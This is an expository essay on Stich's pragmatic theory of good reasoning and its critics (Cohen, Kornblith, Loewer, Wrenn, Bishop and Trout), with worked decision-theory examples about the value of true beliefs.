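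It is also hard to tell from an experiment what strategy a person is using. Stich agreed with Cohen that subjects may misunderstand a question or bring in premises of their own, and that poor motivation, attention or short-term memory can lead to a wrong answer even when the underlying rules of inference are sound. In *Collected Papers, Volume 2*, a review of Stich's essays, Winther (2013) described the dispute over whether people have flawed rules or apply sound ones badly. On the pragmatic account, this distinction matters mostly because the two problems have different remedies. Two students who make the same bad bet hurt their chances of winning equally, but one may need to learn a better rule, while the other may only need a pencil and paper to make up for poor short-term memory.

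None of this shows that the students reason well. Solomon pointed out that the shortcuts psychologists have found do not seem directed at health or happiness any more than at truth. She cited a talk in which Kahneman reported that people misjudge how much they will value future outcomes, and concluded that we may be as handicapped in pursuing happiness as in pursuing truth. If she is right, changing the standard does not turn the errors into successes, and we have to settle case by case whether a given error matters.

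### Relativism

Stich accepted that his account is relativist. One cognitive system may be better for me and another for you, because we want different things or live in different circumstances. The philosopher Edward Stein objected to what he called the relativist picture of rationality, on which what counts as rational may differ from person to person. If there is no independent standard, it seems that any way of reasoning is acceptable.

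Labinaz, who is otherwise critical of Stich, thought that this went too far, because the account does supply standards, although they depend on a person's goals and constraints. Margarita Roulet, who reviewed the book in 1996, reported that relativism did not trouble Stich as long as nobody took it to mean that anything goes. For example, on Goodman's account, the rule of the gambler who thinks that his number is due becomes justified if he still endorses it after reflection, but on Stich's account his endorsement makes no difference. On a roulette wheel with 37 numbers that pays 35 to 1, a $10 bet loses 27 cents on average whichever number he backs, so choosing the "due" number does him no harm. But if the rule leads him to double his stake, he doubles his average loss, which makes it a bad rule for him if he wants money.

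Maria Baghramian and Michael Bishop both saw that Stich's relativism has a fixed element. Bishop called Stich a "methodological monist" because Stich always asks which option is most likely to bring about what someone intrinsically values. In the formula, values and circumstances change from person to person while the method of calculation stays the same. This makes the account less radical than it sounds, but Stich then needs a reason for applying this one method to everyone. He can say that it leaves each person's values in place, whereas veritists and believers in formal consistency ask people to want something they may not want.

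The pragmatic account does not depend on whether people actually reason differently. Richard Nisbett and his colleagues reported that East Asians tend to explain an object's behavior by its relations to its surroundings, while Westerners tend to put the object in a category and apply rules to it. Other researchers have challenged this finding. Even if it is correct, it does not show that the two styles are equally good. On the pragmatic account, that depends on how well each style serves a particular person in a particular place, and the answer might change if that person emigrated. The best strategy may also differ between two people who reason the same way, because one has more at stake or less time.

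### Circularity

We have to use reasoning to find out which reasoning gets us what we value. If our present strategies are poor, our estimates of the probabilities in the formula will be poor too, and we may approve the strategies that misled us. For example, people who judge a medical treatment only by the number of patients who recover may judge reasoning strategies in the same way. If two strategies succeed at the same rate, they will prefer the one they have tried more, because it has more successes.

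Roulet listed circularity and relativism among the obvious objections that Stich discussed in some detail. One good reason not to worry about circularity is that every other standard has the same difficulty. Veritists must reason about which strategies yield true beliefs, and defenders of logic must reason about what is logical. Another is that the account concerns what makes a strategy better, which can be a fact even if we have trouble discovering it. People can also discover that their own strategy works badly. Someone who trusts hunches when he bets can still see that his bank balance is low.

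In practice, the difficulty is worse for the pragmatic account than for some of its rivals. We can often check within days whether forecasts were accurate. Labinaz noted that it is much harder to connect a way of reasoning to a goal such as a fulfilling life, which has many other causes. People who tried to apply the account directly might therefore choose badly, and Bishop has argued that they would do better by their own values if they followed strategic reliabilism. If so, Stich's account could still be the correct standard but would be a poor guide to everyday thinking.

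### Cohen's one world

L. Jonathan Cohen accepted that people might reach different and equally coherent views about ethics and politics, but not about rules of inference. Different people may value different possible worlds, he wrote, but "there is only one world to be known". On this view, there can be only one correct set of rules for learning about it. Stich suspected that Cohen had a point, and admitted that his book had not discussed what his relativism implied about the nature of the world because he had not known what to say.

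The pragmatic account is easier to defend against Cohen than this reply suggests. Suppose a fruit grower and her neighbor both wonder whether there will be a frost tonight. She could lose her crop, so it is worth spending an hour with her instruments. He is deciding whether to bring in a garden chair, so a glance at the sky is enough. They live in the same world, and the same answer is true for both of them, but they should use different strategies.

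Cohen could answer that both neighbors should still follow the same rules of probability, and that they differ only in how much evidence they should collect. This is partly right. Nothing in Stich's account makes a feminist bank teller more probable than a bank teller for anyone, and the rules of probability remain true when they are inconvenient to follow. But when working out what the rules require would take a long time and the stakes are low, a person can do better by using a rough shortcut. Cohen needs to show that there is one best way for everyone to learn the facts, and this does not follow from our all having the same facts to learn.

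Cohen also thought that anyone with an intellectual conscience must believe that he could, in principle, teach everyone else the correct rules. Stich objected that Cohen had not explained what "in principle" meant, or how teaching differs from changing minds by drugs or surgery. Stich thought it plainly false that one could teach the rules to every person with a severe mental disability or dementia. The pragmatic account considers only feasible strategies, so following a rule cannot be the best strategy for someone who cannot learn it.

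### Unranked goals and undefined alternatives

Labinaz concluded that the pragmatic account cannot be used to assess reasoning. He objected to Stich's choice of consequences, not to judging reasoning by its consequences as such, and he described several theories that judge it that way.

Labinaz turns Stich's requirement that alternatives be feasible against his argument about truth. Stich said that some rival notion, TRUTH*, must be more useful than truth. Labinaz replied that people who want to reason better need to know what TRUE* beliefs are like and how someone with our abilities could reach them. A genie could give us such beliefs, but a genie is not a feasible alternative. Until someone describes a strategy that people can use, the existence of a more useful set of beliefs gives nobody a reason to change how they think. This is persuasive as practical advice, but Stich can still recommend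 strategies that people already have, such as a quick guess, whenever they serve a person better than more accurate ones.

Labinaz also argued that Stich's test applies to everyone but often gives no verdict. He asked how we decide which strategy has the most epistemic value when two people tackle the same problem with different goals. Stich would deny that a strategy has any epistemic value apart from what it does for someone, so he can answer that each person has a best strategy and there is nothing further to decide. The objection is stronger when one person has several goals, because the formula gives no result unless those goals are compared, and Stich himself said that comparing intrinsic goals is "no easy task".

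A rough comparison may be enough, however. In the example of the offended friend, peace of mind was worth 100. With the other figures unchanged, the hopeful strategy is best if the friendship is worth less than about 103, the quick strategy if it is worth between 103 and 327, and the slow strategy if it is worth more. A woman who can't put a number on her friendship may still be sure that it matters to her more than ten times as much as an evening's calm, in which case the slow strategy is best. But when the goals are closer in value, or when nobody knows what she wants, the strategies can't be ranked on this account until someone finds out how much she values each goal.

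### Terrible goals

A poisoner who reasons carefully about doses and alibis, and who wants only his victim's death, does well on Stich's test. Solomon complained that Stich did not discuss which goals are appropriate, and thought he might agree with Hume that reason cannot set our ends. She replied that people do argue about goals, for example about the proper aims of science. Labinaz also found nothing in Stich's account that distinguishes valuable goals from others.

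Stich can still condemn the poisoner's reasoning in some ways. In the book he wrote of what is valued by "the person whose interests are relevant to the purposes of the evaluation", who need not be the reasoner. A patient can rate her doctor's way of reading scans by what it does for her. The victim can rate the poisoner's reasoning in the same way, and by her values it is very bad. But Stich cannot show that the poisoner is making a mistake by his own standards, unless his plan also threatens something else he wants, such as his freedom. The other standards have a similar limitation, since the poisoner's beliefs about poisons may be true and his choices perfectly consistent. Showing that he should not want what he wants requires a moral argument, and it is not obvious that a theory of reasoning should supply one.

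The account's implications are less clear when reasoning changes a person's goals. Suppose a man gradually convinces himself that his neighbors deserve to suffer, and then makes them suffer. His way of thinking has been a disaster by his original values and a success by his present ones. Stich's remark that few of us would let a genie adjust our desires to fit the world suggests that we should use the earlier values. But most adults are glad to have outgrown some of what they wanted at 15, and would not want their reasoning since then judged by how well it has served those wishes.

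## The defence of truth as a useful goal

On the pragmatic account, a true belief is worth having if it helps to bring about what someone values. Stich thought this gave truth no special value, because beliefs with some other property might serve people better. Several philosophers have replied that true beliefs are useful to people whatever their goals. If they are right, someone who cares only about health or happiness should still reason in ways that lead to the truth, and Stich's standard will often recommend the same strategies as the veritist's.

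The hardest case for these philosophers is Stich's example of Harry, a traveler who dies in a plane crash because he was right about his departure time.

### Truth as a convention

Lycan agreed with Stich that truth looks much less important when compared with its rivals, but he thought we should keep it for the same reason that we keep driving on the right. It doesn't matter which side of the road we use, as long as we all use the same one. Similarly, we all use the notion of truth to communicate, so replacing it would be difficult and we would gain little.

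Stich doubted that we use the notion of truth much in communication. He also thought the comparison with driving misleading. Drivers can only keep left or right, and the Swedes learned how hard it is to switch. But many notions are similar to truth, so we might reach a better one through small changes to the one we have.

Another problem with the comparison is that, at best, it gives us a reason to keep using the notion of truth, not a reason to want true beliefs. Someone could talk about truth exactly as her neighbors do and still let the genie replace some of her true beliefs with more comfortable ones.

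Lycan's other argument is about how our minds could have evolved. He used the word "gruth" for a property that would be more adaptive for beliefs to have than truth. But he held that natural selection could not have produced a creature whose beliefs consistently had it, because people's lives vary too widely and unpredictably. A mistake about the time would have saved Harry on one particular morning, but no inherited habit of thought could have anticipated that. Lycan guessed that selection could do little better than give us methods that lead to true beliefs.

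Stich accepted the point about gruth but not the guess. He thought truth depends on such an odd relation between brain states and the world that he found it hard to imagine selection being very good at producing true beliefs. He suspected that our minds are more flexible than Lycan supposed and less likely to get things right. He called this a "brutely empirical question" and admitted that neither of them had much evidence.

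Roche and Sober have since shown how organisms that risk forming false beliefs can be fitter than organisms that don't. This fits the case of the rats that avoided harmless flavors, and it counts against anyone who expects selection to eliminate error. It is less of a problem for Lycan, who claimed only that selection could not do much better than methods that tend toward the truth. An animal that never risked a false belief would have to believe almost nothing. But both sides are arguing about what helps creatures reproduce, so even if Lycan is right, we need another argument to show that true beliefs help people get what they want.

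### Choosing a toaster

Kornblith (1993), in *Epistemic Normativity*, offered an argument of this kind. He asked why anyone should follow rules for forming beliefs. W. V. Quine had compared these rules to engineering, since they tell us how to reach a goal, namely truth or successful prediction. But this gives someone without that goal no reason to follow them. Kornblith doubted that all people share any particular goal, so he looked for a reason that would apply to anyone who values anything.

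He found it in the calculation that Stich himself recommended. To choose between two toasters by weighing costs and benefits, we have to work out what would happen if we bought each one, decide how much we value those results, and do some arithmetic. The answer is useful only if we do all of this accurately.

Kornblith then imagined people who care only about happiness and whose minds favor happiness over truth. When they compare the toasters, they form whatever beliefs they are happiest to hold, instead of finding out which toaster would make them happier. Such a person might enjoy believing that the prettier toaster never burns the bread, buy it, and eat burnt toast for years. She would also believe whatever was most pleasant about what she valued. If she tried to check whether her way of thinking served her well, she would have to use the same mind and would be misled again. So Kornblith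 concluded that anyone who wants anything has a practical reason to want a mind that produces true beliefs. He thought other things mattered too, since a perfectly accurate mind would be of little use if it reached its conclusions too late.

This argument rests on a weak assumption, that the minds Stich recommends would have mostly false beliefs. Kornblith thought this was fair because Stich's view would lose its interest if every goal favored the same way of thinking. McGrath, in *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, replied that Stich's supporters should reject the assumption. If true beliefs are as useful as Kornblith claimed, a mind that serves its owner well will have many of them. It might be accurate about approaching cars, steep drops and toasters, and inaccurate only about subjects such as politics, religion or its owner's own qualities.

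In his example, Kornblith also confuses the mind that produces the beliefs most pleasant to hold with the mind that produces the most happiness overall. Stich recommends the second. His account rates a way of thinking by all its results, so burnt toast already counts against the mind that led to it, just as the lost friendship counted against the hopeful strategy in the earlier example. Stich can therefore accept what Kornblith has shown, that pleasant beliefs are a poor route to happiness.

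The remaining disagreement is whether people can be selective about where they are accurate. McGrath thought this was an empirical question about which ways of forming beliefs are available to us. Being selective is hard because beliefs on one subject affect decisions on others. A man's flattering opinion of his driving may seem to concern only his self-image, but it can affect whether he decides to drive home on an icy road. To know which of his false beliefs were harmless, he would need an accurate view of the decisions he would face.

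Kornblith also complained that Stich had changed the subject. Kornblith would believe something against the evidence if doing so would bring about world peace, but he would still think the belief was bad by the standards of evidence. Stich's account doesn't allow for this separate judgement, because it rates ways of thinking by everything a person values. As McGrath noted, Stich would probably not mind this complaint. He wanted to know how we should think, and he doesn't care whether philosophers call the answer "epistemic".

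The general usefulness of true beliefs may not explain why we should follow the evidence in a particular case. McGrath compared two reasons for wearing a seatbelt. When he moves his car from his driveway to the quiet street outside, his only reason to wear one is that it is a good habit, and a little discomfort would outweigh it. On the highway from Philadelphia to New York, he has a strong reason that doesn't depend on habit. Evidence seems to work in the second way. If he thinks his cat is outside and then sees it asleep on the bookshelf, he has a powerful reason to change his mind, and that reason doesn't depend on the benefits of being accurate in general. So Kornblith has not explained everything about evidence, but the general benefits are what matter to someone choosing between ways of reasoning.

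### What an inquiry is worth

In *The Value of Truth*, Loewer (1993) used decision theory to measure how useful the truth is, which Kornblith's argument does not show. Loewer had sketched his argument in 1981 to defend William James's claim that "the truth pays", and in 1993 he used it against Stich.

Loewer's decision maker has beliefs that come in degrees and obey the laws of probability. She revises them by Bayes' theorem, which gives the new probability of a hypothesis *H* after evidence *e* as P(*H*) × P(*e* | *H*) ÷ P(*e*). She assigns a value to each possible result and always chooses the act with the highest expected value.

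Suppose she has to choose an act *d* without knowing which state *S* the world is in, and that *u*(*d*, *S*) is what the act is worth to her in that state. If she acts at once, her decision is worth

V(now) = max Σ P(*S*) × *u*(*d*, *S*)

The sum covers all the states, and "max" means that she picks the act that makes it largest. But she might first make an inquiry, such as checking a timetable, whose results *e* are more likely in some states than in others. Her decision is then worth

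V(after inquiry) = Σ P(*e*) × [max Σ P(*S* | *e*) × *u*(*d*, *S*)]

Here the outer sum covers the possible results, and she picks the best act for each one. The value of the inquiry is the difference:

V(inquiry) = V(after inquiry) − V(now)

This difference is never negative. She could ignore the result and do what she would have done anyway, and that plan is worth exactly V(now), because the probabilities she might end up with average out to the ones she started with. Choosing the best act after each result is at least as good as that plan, and it is better if there is some chance of a result that would make her prefer a different act.

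Loewer's first example has two acts and two states. To make it concrete, imagine a street vendor who has to decide whether to stock umbrellas or sun hats:

| | Rain (60%) | Dry (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Sun hats | 0 | 8 | 3.2 |

Without more information, she should stock umbrellas, which is worth 6 on average. If she can find out for certain what the weather will be, she will earn 10 on rainy days and 8 on dry ones, an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. Learning the truth is therefore worth 3.2 to her.

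Loewer compared this with a policy of forming TRUE* beliefs, using a version of TRUTH* that is the opposite of truth about the weather. The vendor then believes it will be dry whenever it is going to rain, and vice versa. She always stocks the wrong thing and earns nothing, so this policy is worth 0 − 6 = −6. The two policies differ in value by 9.2.

To make the comparison, Loewer had to suppose that the vendor chooses a policy, forgets which one she chose, and takes her beliefs to be true. If she remembered that they were the opposite of the truth, she would reverse them. Anyone who believes that it will rain also believes that it is true that it will rain, so she cannot knowingly settle for a false belief about the weather. Stich's rivals to truth therefore look less like real options, because the genie could give someone TRUE* beliefs but she could not knowingly pursue them herself.

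Most inquiries don't reveal the truth for certain. The formula gives these values for weather forecasts that are right equally often on rainy and dry days:

| How often the forecast is right | Value to the vendor |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0 |
| 75% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 2.28 |
| 100% | 3.2 |

As Loewer noted, greater accuracy never makes an inquiry less valuable and usually makes it more valuable. The 60% forecast is worthless because it would never change her choice. Even after a forecast of dry weather, the chance of rain would still be 50%, and she would still do better with umbrellas. A forecast has to be right more than about 65% of the time to be useful to her.

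### The eight o'clock plane

Loewer then turned to Harry, whose plane leaves at eight and is going to crash. Harry knows only that it leaves at either eight or nine. He has to leave home at seven to catch it if it leaves at eight, but can leave home at eight if it leaves at nine. He thinks that each departure time is equally likely, and that the eight o'clock plane has a 2% chance of crashing. Loewer gave the results these values:

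| | Leaves at eight and crashes (1%) | Leaves at eight and lands safely (49%) | Leaves at nine (50%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave home at seven | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Leave home at eight | 8 | 8 | 11 | 9.5 |

If he makes no inquiry, Harry should leave at seven, which is worth 9.9. If he checks the departure time, he will leave at seven for an eight o'clock plane and at eight for a nine o'clock one. The rival policy gives him the opposite belief about the time, so he does the reverse:

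| Policy | If the plane leaves at eight | If the plane leaves at nine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make no inquiry | 9.8 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Learn the departure time | 9.8 | 11 | 10.4 |
| Believe the opposite | 8 | 10 | 9.0 |

Loewer gives the last policy an average of 8.9 because he lists the loss when the plane leaves at nine as 1.2. That loss should be 11 − 10 = 1, which makes the average 9.0. The correction doesn't change the order of the policies.

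So by Harry's own estimates, he should want to know the truth, although on this occasion it will kill him. Learning it leaves him no worse off than not inquiring. Without an inquiry, the same estimates would lead him to leave at seven to be safe, and he would catch the same plane, so only a false belief would save him.

Loewer conceded that another property would be more useful than truth for Harry's beliefs about his plane's departure time. A belief has this property if acting on it would give him the best possible result given the facts. The property matches truth except when the plane leaves at eight and is going to crash. Beliefs with this property would be worth 10.48 to Harry, compared with 10.4 for true ones.

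But Harry can't seek this property separately. If all he can do is check the timetable, his best way to get a belief with this property is to get a true one, which will have it 99% of the time. To do better he would need to know something about the crash. If he could find out whether his plane was going to leave at eight and land safely, he would set off at seven if so and at eight if not, which is also worth exactly 10.48. So the tailored property does better than the truth about the departure time, but no better than the truth about a more useful question. This seems to me the best answer to Stich's example, since it explains why a few odd beliefs could outperform true ones without giving anyone a reason to aim at anything except the truth.

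### What the proof assumes

Loewer's result applies only to beliefs that could affect a decision. It gives the vendor no reason to want to know how many hairs are on her head, or anything else that would never change what she does. A veritist who thinks every truth has some value needs a different argument.

Loewer's proof also assumes that the inquiry is free and affects her only through her choices. If finding out about the weather cost more than 3.2, she would do better to stock umbrellas without checking. If somebody paid her 10 to form the opposite beliefs, that policy would be worth −6 + 10 = 4, which is more than the truth is worth. Loewer treated such costs and rewards as external to the comparison between truth and its rivals, but on Stich's account they all count. Someone whose main concern is peace of mind gets it from the belief itself, whatever she does next, and the proof does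 not show that she would be better off with the truth. She can still use the formula by subtracting the value of her lost peace of mind from the value of what she would learn.

The proof also requires coherent beliefs. A coherent vendor ignores a forecast that is right 60% of the time, so it does her no harm. A vendor who trusts it completely stocks according to it and earns 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 8 = 5.52 on average, less than the 6 she would have made without seeing it. She correctly believes what the forecast was, but draws the wrong conclusion from it. Loewer admitted that no human being is coherent all the time, and called coherence an ideal that we may fall short of only with an excuse, such as lack of time. The proof shows what people who misjudge probabilities as often as Tversky and Kahneman's students did could gain from a truth if they used it properly. They may gain less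 or even lose by it.

### Real chances and estimated ones

All these figures use the decision maker's own probabilities. Loewer distinguished this subjective value from objective value, which depends on the real chances and is the value the pragmatic account uses. If a man thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads when it really has a 30% chance, it is rational for him to bet on heads, but he would do better to bet on tails.

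Complete information about the state of the world has value on either measure, but partial information can do objective harm. Suppose Harry thinks it 70% likely that his plane leaves at nine, so he will leave home at eight unless he learns otherwise. By his own estimates, checking the timetable is worth 0.54. But suppose the plane really leaves at eight and has a 50% chance of crashing. If he doesn't check the timetable, he misses the plane, which is worth 8. If he does, he leaves at seven and catches it, which is worth 5. Checking leaves him 3 worse off because it corrects his mistake about the departure time but not his mistake about the risk of a crash.

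In Loewer's original problem, the opposite belief would serve Harry better than the truth only if the plane had more than a 30% chance of crashing and Harry didn't know this. If he knew about the danger, he would leave home at eight whichever departure time he believed, so the truth and the opposite belief would both be worth 9.5 to him.

Loewer accepted that people could, in principle, often be in Harry's position, but saw good reason to think that they aren't. People who look up train times catch more trains, and doctors who do tests before treatment get better results. He thought that our estimates are generally close to the real chances, so the subjective and objective values of learning the truth will be close too. He also argued that if humans had typically been in Harry's position, they would not have survived long enough to invent airplanes.

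The remark about survival shows only that our ancestors were accurate enough to stay alive. The examples of trains and doctors are more persuasive, and they don't depend on any theory of what truth is. Truth may be as much a product of human attitudes as money is, and still be useful. But the examples compare true beliefs with ignorance or ordinary mistakes, not with a well-chosen mixture of true and false beliefs, which is the alternative McGrath described. Loewer granted that some other policy might be objectively better than seeking the truth. He replied that nobody could have a reason to adopt it, because learning that it was better would mean learning the facts that made it so.

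### Does truth explain success?

Kornblith and Loewer held that beliefs are useful because they are true. Wrenn (2010), in *True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable*, accepted that useful beliefs are often true but denied that their truth is what makes them useful. He gave the example of two brands of hammer, one sturdy and blue, the other fragile and yellow. The blue hammers are better for driving nails because they are sturdy, not because they are blue.

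Wrenn criticised what he called the standard argument for the usefulness of truth. According to this argument, if your belief that an action will bring about a result is true, and you take that action, you will get the result. Your other true beliefs are useful because you can infer from them what to do. But the argument leaves out two ways things can go wrong. You may correctly believe that aspirin will cure your headache, but fail to cure it because a prankster has filled the bottle with sugar pills. You may also start from true beliefs and infer something false.

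He therefore defined a class of "helpful" beliefs. A belief about how to get a result is helpful if acting on it would get the result, and any other belief is helpful if you would infer only helpful beliefs from it. Some false beliefs are helpful, because people sometimes succeed through a lucky mistake, and some true beliefs are not. Stich had shown that we can define a property like truth for any interpretation function we choose. One such function assigns "1 + 1 = 2" to every helpful belief and "1 + 1 = 3" to every other belief, so that the helpful beliefs, and only those, are TRUE*.

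Wrenn's argument is that this property "screens off" truth from success. One property screens off another if, once we know that something has the first, learning that it also has the second does not change the probability of the result:

P(success | helpful and true) = P(success | helpful) = 1

Suppose people act on 100 true beliefs and succeed 90 times, and act on 100 false ones and succeed 10 times. True beliefs look much more useful, but among the 100 beliefs that helped, the 10 false ones led to success just as the 90 true ones did. Wrenn concluded that truth goes along with success without causing it, as blueness goes along with driving nails.

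This argument proves too much, because it would also show that sturdiness is not useful in a hammer. We can call a hammer "able" if it would drive the nail when used. Able hammers always succeed, whether or not they are sturdy, so ability screens off sturdiness just as helpfulness screens off truth. Yet sturdiness was Wrenn's own example of a property that really is useful. Wrenn agreed that we should not let a property invented for the purpose screen off a genuine one, but replied that helpfulness is no more artificial than truth, because our ordinary interpretation function is also a jumble of different relations between brain states and the world.

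Even if that is right, Wrenn defined helpful beliefs as the ones that lead to success, so saying that they do does not explain why. The belief about aspirin was helpful to someone whose headache went away because aspirin relieves headaches and there was aspirin in the bottle. The first fact makes the belief true. Similarly, once we know that a door is unlocked, whether someone turned the key makes no difference to our chance of opening it, but turning the key may still be what unlocked it.

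Even if Wrenn's argument worked, it would not refute Kornblith or Loewer. Loewer's calculations depend only on how likely the vendor is to do well if she learns the truth, so the results are the same whether truth causes her success or merely accompanies it. The argument threatens only his further claim that true beliefs are worth seeking because they are true. Nor does it affect Kornblith's conclusion that we have practical reasons to want minds that produce true beliefs. Wrenn himself allowed that we may benefit from pursuing the truth, just as a shopper who can't judge how sturdy a hammer is has good reason to look for a blue one if blue hammers tend to be sturdy.

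His example of a dart player shows how to fill one of the gaps in the standard argument. She believes correctly that the crowd will cheer if she hits the bull's-eye. She aims for it and misses, so her true belief does her no good. But she can only choose to aim at the bull's-eye, not to hit it, and to decide whether to aim at it she also needs an accurate idea of how often she misses.

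## Reliable, affordable reasoning about things that matter

Loewer's vendor gained from learning the truth about the weather because it took no time, effort or money and she had a decision to make. But finding out the truth usually takes time, and most truths would not change anything we do. A standard between truth alone and goals alone could judge reasoning by the true beliefs it produces, the resources needed to reach them, and whether they matter. *Strategic Reliabilism* (Bishop and Trout, 2008) defends a standard of this kind. Some psychologists have reached a similar position by studying ecological rationality, the fit between a reasoning strategy and the environment in which someone uses it.

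### Scoring a strategy

Suppose Susan has to predict which applicants will succeed in graduate school. She relies mostly on letters of recommendation, while a colleague relies on exam results. Bishop and Trout would compare the two strategies by their reliability scores. A strategy's score is the proportion of its judgments that are true, over the range of problems on which a given person in a given environment can expect to use it. Susan could estimate both scores by trying the strategies on a representative sample of past applicants.

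Imagine that 80 of every 100 applicants come from universities Susan knows well, and that the strategies do as follows:

| Strategy | Right about the 80 from familiar universities | Right about the other 20 | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 85% | 50% | 78% |
| Exam results | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Letters for familiar universities, exam results for the rest | 85% | 75% | 83% |

Letters have a higher score than exam results, but Bishop and Trout also want a strategy to be robust. A robust strategy has wide scope, so it applies to many problems, and it is consistent, so it is reliable in every part of its range that the user can identify beforehand. Letters are inconsistent here, much as our color vision is better in daylight than under artificial light. Susan could make them more reliable by using them only for universities she knows, but then she could judge fewer applicants.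 The mixed strategy avoids this problem, although she has to learn two methods and check each time which to use.

Bishop and Trout gave no formula for weighing scope against consistency, and said that the right balance depends largely on the reasoner's resources. Their theory therefore clearly ranks strategies when one is better in nearly every respect, but otherwise leaves a good deal to judgment.

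### Time and significance

Bishop and Trout weigh the time a strategy takes to learn and use against its benefit, which they measure by the true beliefs it produces about significant problems. In their view, someone who reasons well about important things is a better reasoner than someone who reasons even more reliably about useless ones.

A woman with half an hour and 30 equally significant questions will end up with 24 true beliefs on average if she uses the quick strategy (80% right in 1 minute), and about one if she uses the slow strategy (95% right in 30 minutes). If only one of the questions matters, she should use the slow strategy on it. Applying strategic reliabilism therefore requires knowing which questions are significant, just as applying the pragmatic account required knowing what a right answer was worth to her, so both depend on people's values. Bishop and Trout think there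 are objective reasons to work on some problems rather than others, but they allow that someone might prefer to define significance by a person's own interests.

Goldman worried that this requirement would favor wishful thinking. He wrote that if good reasoning must address "positively significant" problems, then Hume's brilliant essay on the immortality of the soul must be bad reasoning. Bishop and Trout replied that significance is a property of the problem, not the answer. In their view, it helps decide which questions deserve attention, and the reasoning is then judged only by its reliability and the resources it uses.

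Stich's view differs, since it implied that the hopeful strategy was better for the woman who wanted only peace of mind about whether she had offended a friend. A strategic reliabilist might tell her that the question isn't worth her time. But if she takes it up, the comfort she would get from one answer is no reason to use a strategy that favors that answer. So strategic reliabilism considers the effort a strategy takes and the relevance of the question as well as truth.

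### Predicting how long things take

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate the time or money a project will need. The Sydney Opera House was finished 10 years late, and Denver's airport was 16 months late and $2.8 billion over budget. Bishop and Trout trace the error to what they call an internal approach, in which we divide the project into steps, estimate each one, and add a little extra time for accidents. We leave out particular accidents because each is unlikely, but the chance that at least one will happen is often high. If ten independent things each have a 10% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

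They recommend an external approach, which begins with how long similar projects have taken. A philosopher who has six months to write an article should first check her CV to see how many articles she writes a year, and only then ask whether this one is unusual. She should be careful with that second step, because she may expect to be faster than when she had small children or a heavy teaching load, while overlooking the advantages she has lost since and the new problems she can't foresee.

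The external approach does well by all of Bishop and Trout's measures because it is quick, applies to many kinds of project, and concerns things that matter to people. But the overruns they list show only how badly the usual approach can fail. To compare the two approaches' reliability scores, we would also need to know how accurate forecasts from past projects would have been.

Statistical prediction rules are simple formal rules for making predictions. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout (2005) reported that on a wide variety of problems these rules are at least as reliable as human experts, and typically more reliable. A reviewer of the book noted that experts make the predictions worse when they also consider evidence that a rule leaves out. Anyone who uses such a rule must accept some mistakes that she thinks she could have avoided, because she will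 usually do worse by trusting her own judgment.

### Neta's objection

Ram Neta called strategic reliabilism a "mongrel" theory because it mixes practical matters, such as significance and limited resources, into the evaluation of reasoning. As Bishop and Trout describe his argument, he preferred "Unsullied Reliabilism", on which excellent reasoning is simply reliable reasoning. He held that the evidence supports both theories equally and that the purer theory was more probable to begin with. We can write the argument in terms of the odds of the strategic theory *S* against the unsullied theory *U*, given evidence *E*:

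P(*S* | *E*) ÷ P(*U* | *E*) = [P(*S*) ÷ P(*U*)] × [P(*E* | *S*) ÷ P(*E* | *U*)]

If the evidence is equally likely on both theories, the last factor is 1 and the purer theory keeps its lead.

Bishop and Trout denied that the evidence is neutral. The evidence is largely advice from psychologists who study how to reason better. They concentrate on problems such as diagnosing illness and predicting violence, and they prefer methods that people can easily use. Strategic reliabilism explains these two facts and the purer theory doesn't. But Neta could reply that psychologists study illness because people care about it, which doesn't show that caring about the right things is part of reasoning well.

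Neta also imagined a brilliant philosopher who reasons reliably about insignificant problems, and he thought her reasoning was excellent. Bishop and Trout answered that her problems are significant to her, if only professionally. They then imagined a man obsessed with the distance between his shoelaces. He reasons about it with perfect reliability, but he falls down stairs, walks in front of cars and forgets to eat. They did not want to call him as good a reasoner as Darwin.

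We can describe this man without settling the dispute. He is good at answering his question but bad at choosing which questions to answer, just as someone can play chess superbly when she should be collecting her children from school. Neta is entitled to a word for the first skill. But someone who wants to reason better has to decide what to think about and for how long, and the purer theory doesn't help with either decision.

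### Good reasoning and good results

Bishop and Trout also appealed to what they call the Aristotelian Principle, that in the long run people who reason better tend to get better practical results. They think any reasonable theory should account for this link, and that Neta's does not account for it well, since most truths are not useful.

Stich used the principle against Bishop and Trout in a review of their book, *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgement* (2006). In a passage they quote, he cited research by the psychologist Shelley Taylor and her colleagues finding that HIV patients with unrealistically optimistic beliefs coped better and that their infection progressed more slowly. He argued that if good reasoning leads to good outcomes, it will be unreliable in some areas.

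Bishop and Trout replied that the principle describes what usually happens and is not part of the definition of good reasoning. On their view, when a false belief would help a patient, using the reliable strategy is still better reasoning, but she may have a stronger practical or moral reason not to use it. They differ most from Stich here. He thinks there are only values, none of them specifically about knowledge, while they think that gathering accurate information has its own standard, which usually but not always agrees with prudence and morality.

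Measuring reasoning by its reliability has one advantage over the pragmatic account. Someone who defines good reasoning by its good results cannot then use the reasoning to explain the results. If we measure reasoning by its reliability, it is a real discovery that better reasoners do better, because it could have turned out otherwise. But this doesn't tell the optimistic patient what to do. She still has to weigh the advice to reason reliably against everything else she cares about, much as she would on the pragmatic account.

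### A pragmatist's reasons to adopt the theory

In his chapter of *Stich and His Critics* (2009), Bishop argued that a pragmatist should prefer strategic reliabilism on pragmatic grounds. He expected our attachment to truth to outlast Stich's arguments, so he suggested treating that attachment as another human limit, like the limits of memory, time and patience that Stich already took into account. A theory could keep truth at its center because that is how we think, and find some way to allow false beliefs when they serve us better.

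Stich agreed that this could work in principle. If direct pragmatic advice were impossible or very hard to follow, a kind of reliabilism might serve people better by their own values. But he wasn't sure what Bishop thought our attraction to truth prevented. Bishop might have meant that philosophers can hardly bring themselves to recommend a strategy that yields fewer truths. Stich replied that he found it easy to recommend one, and that Bishop and Trout had criticized Cohen for doing much the same. Stich thought Bishop more likely meant that ordinary people cannot adopt strategies that lead them to beliefs they take to be false, so nobody should recommend such strategies. Stich knew of no studies showing that people cannot adopt them, and Bishop had offered no evidence that the attraction would survive Stich's arguments about truth.

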